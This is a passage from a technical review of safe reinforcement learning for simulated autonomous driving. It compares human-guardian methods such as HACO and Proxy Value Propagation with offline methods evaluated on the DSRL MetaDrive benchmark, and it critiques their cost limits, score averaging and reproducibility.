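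Li, Peng and Zhou turned the trial into a full method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO). The person decides when to take over, so the method needs no switch and no *g*(*a* | *s*). It doesn't use the environment's reward or crash cost either. The learner trains mainly on a proxy value, a Q-function trained to rate the person's action above the learner's whenever the person takes over. Ordinary Q-learning updates, without the reward, spread these ratings to earlier states.

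The second signal is a penalty for causing a takeover. EGPO charges 1 for each takeover step, but people react late, and by the time they grab the wheel the learner may already be correcting its mistake. HACO therefore charges only for the first step of a takeover, and the amount depends on how far the two actions differ:

takeover cost = 1 − cos(angle between the learner's action and the person's)

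If the learner goes straight at full throttle and the person brakes in a straight line, the cost is 2. If the person instead keeps going straight at a fifth of the throttle, the two actions point the same way and the cost is 0, so the formula cannot penalize a learner whose only mistake is driving too fast.

HACO trained for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, on 50 scenarios. The person drove for 8,316 of these steps. On 50 new scenarios, the learner had a success rate of 83% and an episodic cost of 0.79, averaged over three runs with one person supervising each. SAC with reward shaping had about the same success rate after a million steps, but had around 2,770 violations during training, compared with 30 for HACO.

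Success fell sharply, to 40%, when people took over less often and for longer. With a flat penalty of 1 per takeover, the learner stayed parked at the start, and with no penalty it drove off the road, as in EGPO. Each of these variants may have been run only once. HACO's policies also drove timidly, which Li, Peng and Zhou attribute to the human drivers, who usually rescued the car by slowing down.

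### Learning from a poor teacher

EGPO's switch assumes that the expert is right. If the expert prefers to stay behind a slow car, it gives overtaking a low probability, and the learner never gets to try. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, replaced this test with a comparison of expected results. Their teacher takes over only if

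*V*_teacher(*s*) − E[*Q*_teacher(*s*, *a*_learner)] > *δ*

The first term is the return the teacher expects if it drives from this point on, the second is the return if the learner acts now and the teacher drives afterwards, and *δ* is a tolerance. The teacher therefore allows an overtaking maneuver with a high estimated return, even if it would never try the maneuver itself. Several networks estimate these returns, and the teacher also takes over when their estimates differ widely, which is a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

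This method again uses neural teachers and the environment's reward, so its experiments involved no human participants or human data. Xue and colleagues trained it with strong, medium and weak teachers on 100 MetaDrive scenarios and tested it on 50 others, using four random seeds. The learner converged within 200,000 steps with each teacher and outperformed the imperfect ones, while EGPO performed about as well as its teacher. The new method also had a lower safety cost during training.

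Its safety bound grows with 1/(1 − *γ*), while EGPO's grows with the square of that, so with *γ* = 0.99 the factor is 100 instead of 10,000. But the new bound has an extra term for how much more reward the shared driving collects than the teacher would alone. The guarantee therefore loosens when the learner surpasses its teacher, because the teacher's record no longer describes what the car is doing.

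### Proxy values with fixed labels

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) returned to training with human guardians and no reward. They had first presented the method at NeurIPS in 2023. HACO only pushes the value of the person's action above that of the learner's, and nothing limits how far apart the two values can drift. Proxy Value Propagation sets fixed targets of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action the person overruled. Q-learning then passes these targets backward through the rest of the driving, multiplying by *γ* at each step. With *γ* = 0.99, an action ten steps before a state worth +1 gets a value of about 0.90.

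Peng, Mo and colleagues tried giving the learner a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the actions the person overruled, but it learned nothing useful. The car never carries out an overruled action, so there is no next state from which to calculate that action's value, and only the +1 can enter training. The learner then gets the most reward by driving badly, because the person keeps taking over.

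Two further changes made training steadier. Half of each batch comes from the person's driving, so that short but vital lessons, such as how to pull away at the start, don't get lost among the learner's own steps. The learner also stops adding random variation to its actions. On a five-point survey scale where higher scores meant less stress, participants gave the method 4.7 and HACO 2.3. Jittery driving was a common complaint.

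Five people with driver's licenses took part. After 40,000 steps in MetaDrive, 14,600 of them with a person driving, the success rate on new scenarios was 86%. The episodic cost was 0.90, higher than HACO's original 0.79. The success rate may be somewhat inflated because the researchers tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best.

HACO did worse in this comparison than in its original paper, reaching only 14% success even though people drove for 19,200 of its 40,000 steps. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the drop, since Peng, Li and Zhou worked on both papers. Participants in the later test used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, and the later paper gives no spread for HACO, which suggests a single run. A ranking based on a handful of people is fragile when results depend this much on who supervises and which controls they use.

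Peng, Mo and colleagues also bound the expected number of unwanted actions in training, again with later steps discounted:

*S* ≤ (*κ* + *εψ*)/(1 − *γ*)

Here *κ* is the rate at which the person fails to stop a bad action, *ε* is the person's own error rate and *ψ* is the share of steps the person drives. If the person misses a bad action in 0.1% of steps, errs in 1% and drives 37% of the time, the bound is (0.001 + 0.0037) × 100 = 0.47, out of a possible 100. This bound is much tighter than EGPO's because it assumes that the person rarely misses a danger, which is doubtful after an hour of watching a screen. The researchers list constant attention among the method's requirements.

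### Showing the person what comes next

Cai and colleagues reduce this burden by drawing the learner's predicted path on the screen. Every ten steps, or once a second, the display shows where the car would go if it kept repeating its current action. The person takes over if the path ends in a crash or otherwise looks wrong.

The method, Predictive Preference Learning, also gets more out of each correction. If the learner heads for a parked van and the person steers left, the learner would probably make the same mistake a moment later. So the method applies the person's preference to the current state and to the next four predicted ones, which yields five training examples. For each state *s*, the learner minimizes

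−log *σ*(*β*[log *π*(*a*_person | *s*) − log *π*(*a*_learner | *s*)])

where *π* is the learner's policy and *σ* is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the person's action becomes more likely relative to the learner's. A second term copies the person's actions directly, as in behavior cloning. Looking further ahead gives more examples but worse ones, because a left turn that is right now may be wrong half a second later. Four steps worked best.

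With five participants, the success rate was 76% after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them taken by a person. Training took 12 minutes. Proxy Value Propagation reached 46% in the same number of steps, 4,900 of them taken by a person. This is consistent with its earlier result of 86%, because that result took four times as much training. The main comparison lists success, reward and the share of the route completed. It doesn't include crashes, so it shows faster learning but not necessarily safer driving.

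A real car cannot run the simulator ahead to predict the path, so Cai and colleagues tried a simple bicycle model that treats all other traffic as stationary. The success rate fell only slightly, from 81% to 78%, in a test that used a neural expert in place of the person.

### When the learner asks for help

*Predictive Preference Learning* still needs a person to watch the screen. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), by the same three researchers, has the car monitor itself instead. A Q-function learns from past takeovers how likely a person would be to step in, and the car requests help when that value is high. The requests become rarer as the car's driving improves.

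That saves human effort but removes a safeguard. Peng, Mo and colleagues had argued against relying on the machine to request help, because a passenger is at risk whenever it fails to do so. The Q-function can extend its estimates to states in which no one has intervened, but it is most likely to miss dangers unlike any in training.

A physical vehicle would be a harder test of both approaches. In 2021 Peng and colleagues sketched a setup in which a person supervises a small ground robot through its camera, and in 2025 Cai and colleagues still listed physical robots as future work for their method. The display Cai and colleagues use refreshes once a second, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 11 meters.

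## Learning to drive safely from recorded data alone

Some crashes still happen with a guardian, and a human guardian has to watch the whole time. Offline reinforcement learning avoids both problems by training only on recordings, although these usually include some crashes that happened during recording. Li and colleagues had only about an hour of recorded driving for their 2022 benchmark. Later papers use a much larger collection, Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), which Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

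### What goes wrong without new driving

Suppose every recorded driver who came up behind a broken-down van either braked or steered left. A Q-function still assigns a value to steering right, and nothing in the data prevents that value from being far too high. Because training favors the actions with the highest values, it tends to select those whose values are overestimated. A learner in the simulator would steer right, hit a barrier and correct its estimate, but one trained only on recordings can't correct the error before it is tested. Conservative Q-learning therefore lowers the value of unrecorded actions, and later methods stay close to the recordings in other ways.

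Small errors in estimated cost matter more when a policy has to meet a cost limit. In offline training, there are no recent drives to measure, so the Lagrangian multiplier is adjusted using an estimate of the policy's cost. With a limit of 10, a policy whose true average cost is 12 may have an estimated cost of 9. The multiplier then shrinks toward zero, and the policy keeps exceeding the limit. If the true cost is 8 and the estimate is 11, the multiplier keeps growing and the car drives more and more cautiously. Without a limit, such errors do little harm as long as better actions still rank above worse ones. Liu and colleagues see this sensitivity to errors as the key challenge for methods that rely on Q-functions.

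### How Liu and colleagues built the collection

The team trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms on each task, including CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and SAC, and varied the cost limit during training. This produced a mix of cautious and reckless behavior. They pooled the trajectories (step-by-step records of whole episodes) and plotted each one by its total cost and total reward. A density filter then discarded some trajectories from the crowded parts of the plot. The resulting dataset covers a wide range of rewards and costs, but it doesn't show how often each kind of behavior would occur in practice.

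DSRL has over 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks. Nine of the tasks use MetaDrive, each with 1,000 trajectories of up to 1,000 steps. The other 29 involve simulated robots. Each MetaDrive task has a name, such as "easysparse" or "harddense", that combines one of three difficulty levels with one of three traffic levels. Liu and colleagues do not define the difficulty levels, but *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as levels of road complexity.

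The MetaDrive recordings may have a different origin from the rest. According to the DSRL paper's appendix, the recorded cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the rule that also controls MetaDrive's traffic, with varying levels of aggressiveness. The paper doesn't explain how these cars relate to the trained experts in its main text. If most of the recordings came from the rule-following cars, a policy that copies the data is mostly copying a simple car-following rule.

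The cost also differs. In DSRL it comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding, whereas the simulator's documented cost function doesn't check speed. The published scores don't separate these sources, so a DSRL cost of 10 could come from a car that scraped along a van or from one that drove too fast but hit nothing.

DSRL also includes filters that make the data harder to learn from. One thins out the trajectories. Another removes trajectories with high reward and low cost, leaving a "tempting" dataset in which high reward mostly comes with high cost. A third relabels some high-cost trajectories as having low cost and high reward. Liu and colleagues report results with these filters only for the robot tasks, where most methods became safer with more data.

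### How DSRL scores a policy

DSRL rescales both reward and cost so that tasks can be averaged:

normalized reward = (*R* − *R*_min) / (*R*_max − *R*_min)

normalized cost = (*C* + *ε*) / (*κ* + *ε*)

*R* and *C* are the policy's total reward and total cost per episode, and *κ* is the cost limit. *R*_min and *R*_max are the lowest and highest total rewards on record for the task. The small number *ε* only prevents division by zero when the limit is 0. A normalized reward of 1 equals the best recorded drive, however many crashes that drive included. (The paper's formula also multiplies the reward by 100, but its tables don't.)

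The standard protocol for MetaDrive uses cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. Researchers train with three random seeds per limit, test each policy for 20 episodes, and average the results. A policy with an average normalized cost below 1 counts as safe.

This average can hide a violation. A policy with an episodic cost of 15 at all three limits has normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe although it exceeds the strictest limit by half. More generally, a policy with the same episodic cost *C* at every limit scores

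*C* × (1/10 + 1/20 + 1/40) / 3 ≈ 0.058 × *C*

and passes as long as *C* is no higher than about 17. Liu and colleagues chose several limits because they wanted to test whether a method adapts to different safety requirements. But a method that ignores the limit completely can still pass.

The limits are also loose. Li and colleagues used a limit of 1 in their 2022 benchmark. On DSRL's medium tasks, the highest cost of any recorded trajectory is 50, so a limit of 40 excludes only the worst driving.

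### The 2023 results

In their main text, Liu and colleagues average results over only three of the nine MetaDrive tasks. The table below gives the averages over all nine, from their appendix, and its last column shows the number of tasks with a normalized cost below 1.

| Method | Normalized reward | Normalized cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, all data | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0 of 9 |
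| Behavior cloning, safe data | 0.18 | 0.58 | 8 of 9 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.42 | 0.80 | 7 of 9 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.54 | 2.05 | 1 of 9 |
| CPQ | −0.06 | 0.06 | 9 of 9 |
| COptiDICE | 0.58 | 2.77 | 0 of 9 |

Behavior cloning on safe data, which uses only trajectories that meet the cost limit, appears unsafe in the main text because of the choice of tasks. Its average cost there is 1.2 over three tasks, which include hardsparse, the only task it failed, with a cost of 3.25. Over all nine tasks, its average cost is 0.58.

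The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats driving as a sequence to continue, much as a language model continues a text. At each step, its input includes the recent states and actions, along with the total reward and total cost still to come. In training, these totals come from the rest of the recorded trajectory. In the test, the user sets a target reward and a cost budget at the start, and the program subtracts the reward and cost from each step as the car drives. CDT was the only method in the table to combine a moderate reward with an average cost below 1.

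BCQ-Lag trains a model to propose actions like the recorded ones, picks among the proposals with a Q-function, and penalizes cost with a Lagrangian multiplier. COptiDICE estimates weights that make the recorded steps resemble the behavior of the best policy within the cost limit, then learns from the weighted data. Both earned more reward than CDT but far exceeded the limit on average.

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) treats actions unlike the recorded ones as unsafe and lowers their value. It is within the limit on all nine tasks, but its negative reward means that it did worse than the worst recorded drive. If its episodic cost was about the same at each limit, a normalized cost of 0.06 corresponds to a cost of about 1 per drive. A car that ran off the road soon after the start would get about that cost and a similarly low reward, so CPQ may have stayed within the limits without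 being able to keep the car on the road.

### Treating the limit as a ceiling

A weakness of CDT is that it treats the cost budget as a target to match. If a user asks for a cost of 10, CDT imitates trajectories that had a cost of about 10, and there may be few of those. Yet a drive with a cost of 2 also meets the limit and may be a better example. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating reward as a target and cost as a ceiling.

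Their method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), first discards every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the limit *κ*. It then shifts the remaining cost totals upward:

new cost-to-go = recorded cost-to-go + (*κ* − total cost of the trajectory)

With a limit of 10, a trajectory with a total cost of 4 now starts with a budget of 10 instead of 4. After a step with a cost of 1, the budget is 9, and the drive ends with 6 left. Every training example starts from the same budget, so the model learns from the full range of safe driving.

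Su and colleagues also tested a simpler fix, which was to give CDT a stricter budget than the real limit. On the mediummean task, CDT's normalized cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 with budgets of 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent of the limit. B2R had a cost of 0.63 and slightly more reward. This is good evidence that B2R's gain comes from more than an extra safety margin, at least on that task.

Their theoretical guarantee is less convincing. It is supposed to bound the probability that the cost exceeds the limit, but the last step of the proof only shows that the cost stays below the limit plus half the safety margin, so the claimed bound doesn't follow.

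### Tracking a budget during the drive

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, take a different approach called Budget-Conditioned Reachability RL (BCRL). It first ignores reward and estimates, for each state and action, the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve. It then adds a remaining budget *b* to what the policy observes. An action is acceptable only if its lowest achievable cost is no more than *b*. After each step with cost *c*, the budget becomes

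*b*_new = (*b* − *c*) / *γ*

With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99 and a budget of 10, a step with a crash, which has a cost of 1, leaves a budget of (10 − 1)/0.99 ≈ 9.09. The remainder is divided by *γ* because later costs count slightly less in the constraint.

During training, BCRL pairs each recorded step with random budgets large enough to make the recorded action acceptable. This lets it use all the data, including the crashes, and train a single policy that can handle any limit. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the method stays within the limit when the environment is deterministic and the cost estimates are exact. MetaDrive is roughly deterministic, because its randomness comes mainly from the map and the initial traffic. Getting exact cost estimates from recorded data is a long-standing problem in offline learning that no theorem removes. The policy also has no hard block on unacceptable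 actions and avoids them only by staying close to its training data.

### Who leads under the standard protocol

The next table compares recent methods at the original cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. TraC learns from trajectories sorted into desirable and undesirable. LSPC learns a model of safe actions and searches among those actions for high reward. CAPS switches between policies with different trade-offs, and CCAC takes the cost limit as an input.

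| Method | Normalized reward | Normalized cost | Tasks within the limit | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2R | 0.72 | 0.62 | 9 of 9 | Su and colleagues |
| BCRL | 0.69 | 0.81 | 9 of 9 | Brahmanage and Kumar |
| LSPC | 0.74 | 1.24 | 2 of 9 | Brahmanage and Kumar |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.54 | 9 of 9 | Brahmanage and Kumar |
| TraC | 0.35 | 0.05 | 9 of 9 | Su and colleagues |
| CCAC | −0.06 | 0.07 | 9 of 9 | Brahmanage and Kumar |

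B2R has the highest reward among the methods that meet the cost limit on every task. Its reward is 70 percent higher than CDT's 2023 result, and its cost is lower. However, its lead over BCRL is small, and the scores come from separate papers. CCAC has almost the same scores as CPQ, so knowing that a method is safe on nine tasks is of little use without also knowing its reward.

Even B2R's record of nine safe tasks out of nine depends on averaging across cost limits. On easysparse, Su and colleagues report a normalized cost of 0.26 at a limit of 10, 1.08 at 20 and 0.81 at 40. The policy trained for a limit of 20 therefore slightly exceeded it, with an average cost of about 21.6, but the task still counts as safe because the mean of the three normalized costs is below 1.

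The scores don't follow the difficulty labels. B2R's normalized reward is about 0.77 on the easy tasks, 0.9 on the medium ones and 0.5 on the hard ones. Rewards are normalized using the lowest and highest recorded reward on each task, so a score measures how close a policy comes to the best recorded drive on that task and can't be used to tell which roads are easier.

### Stricter limits

Some papers change the limits, so their normalized costs are on a different scale. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a single limit of 10. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of 5. A policy with an episodic cost of 8 would have a normalized cost of 0.47 under the standard protocol, 0.8 at a limit of 10 and 1.6 at a limit of 5.

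Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, builds on an earlier one, FISOR. Both treat a state as feasible if some policy could avoid all future violations from there, and as infeasible otherwise. A car moving at 80 km/h five meters behind a parked van, for example, is in an infeasible state. The policy learns to increase reward in feasible states and only to reduce danger in infeasible ones. When driving, FOCAL generates several candidate actions, discards those it estimates to be unsafe and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If it estimates that all are unsafe, it takes the least dangerous.

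Both methods stay within a cost limit of 5 per episode on all nine MetaDrive tasks. FISOR has an average reward of 0.36 and a normalized cost of 0.25, while FOCAL has 0.35 and 0.70. FOCAL therefore shows no clear advantage over FISOR on MetaDrive, although it ran about 12 times faster on a simulated walking robot. Both methods try to avoid every violation, but FOCAL still has an average cost of 3.5 per episode before normalization.

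Keswani and colleagues didn't include B2R or BCRL in their comparison. Su and colleagues had tested B2R at the same limit on three MetaDrive tasks, so the scores can be compared. Each cell gives normalized reward, then normalized cost.

| Task | B2R | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| easysparse | 0.60, 0.00 | 0.38, 0.53 | 0.26, 0.31 |
| mediummean | 0.74, 0.08 | 0.39, 0.08 | 0.65, 0.94 |
| harddense | 0.42, 0.14 | 0.30, 0.34 | 0.30, 0.59 |

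A year earlier, B2R had a higher reward and a lower cost than FOCAL on all three tasks. These are only a third of the MetaDrive tasks, but the result suggests that CDT's trouble with strict cost limits (it stayed within a limit of 5 on only four of nine tasks) isn't a flaw of sequence models in general.

### How reliable the scores are

Repeated runs of the same method can give very different results. When Su and colleagues reran CDT on mediummean, its reward rose from the 0.45 reported in 2023 to 0.81, and its cost rose from 0.75 to 1.92, which changed the result from safe to unsafe. Behavior cloning on all data is an even simpler check because it doesn't use the cost limit. Its 2023 score corresponds to an episodic cost of about 35, while the score that Keswani and colleagues report corresponds to 16, with nearly the same reward (0.42 and 0.40). Differences in software or network settings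 may explain the gap in cost, which is far larger than the differences between the leading methods.

Another problem is which version of a policy researchers test. Brahmanage and Kumar reran LSPC and scored the policy from the end of training. To address a discrepancy in the results, they separately compared BCRL with the best policy LSPC produced. Finding the best of several saved policies requires testing them all in the simulator, which a method limited to recorded data couldn't do. Su and colleagues stopped training early when the reward stopped improving, and the same objection applies if they measured that reward in test drives.

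Measured safety can also get worse with more safe data. Su and colleagues trained B2R on random subsets of the safe trajectories, with a cost limit of 10, and describe the decline in performance as graceful. On the mediummean task, however, the normalized cost was 0.33 with 5 percent of the data, 2.57 with 20 percent and 0.09 with half of it. More data should not make a policy so much more dangerous, so three training runs per setting are probably too few to measure its safety.

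Keswani and colleagues point out that DSRL's criterion constrains only the average cost across drives, not the cost of each one. DSRL also has no success rate, so a reader can't tell how often the car reached its destination. Liu and colleagues describe no separate set of test maps, so a good DSRL score shows that a policy learned to drive well on the kind of roads in its recordings, but not how it would do on new ones.
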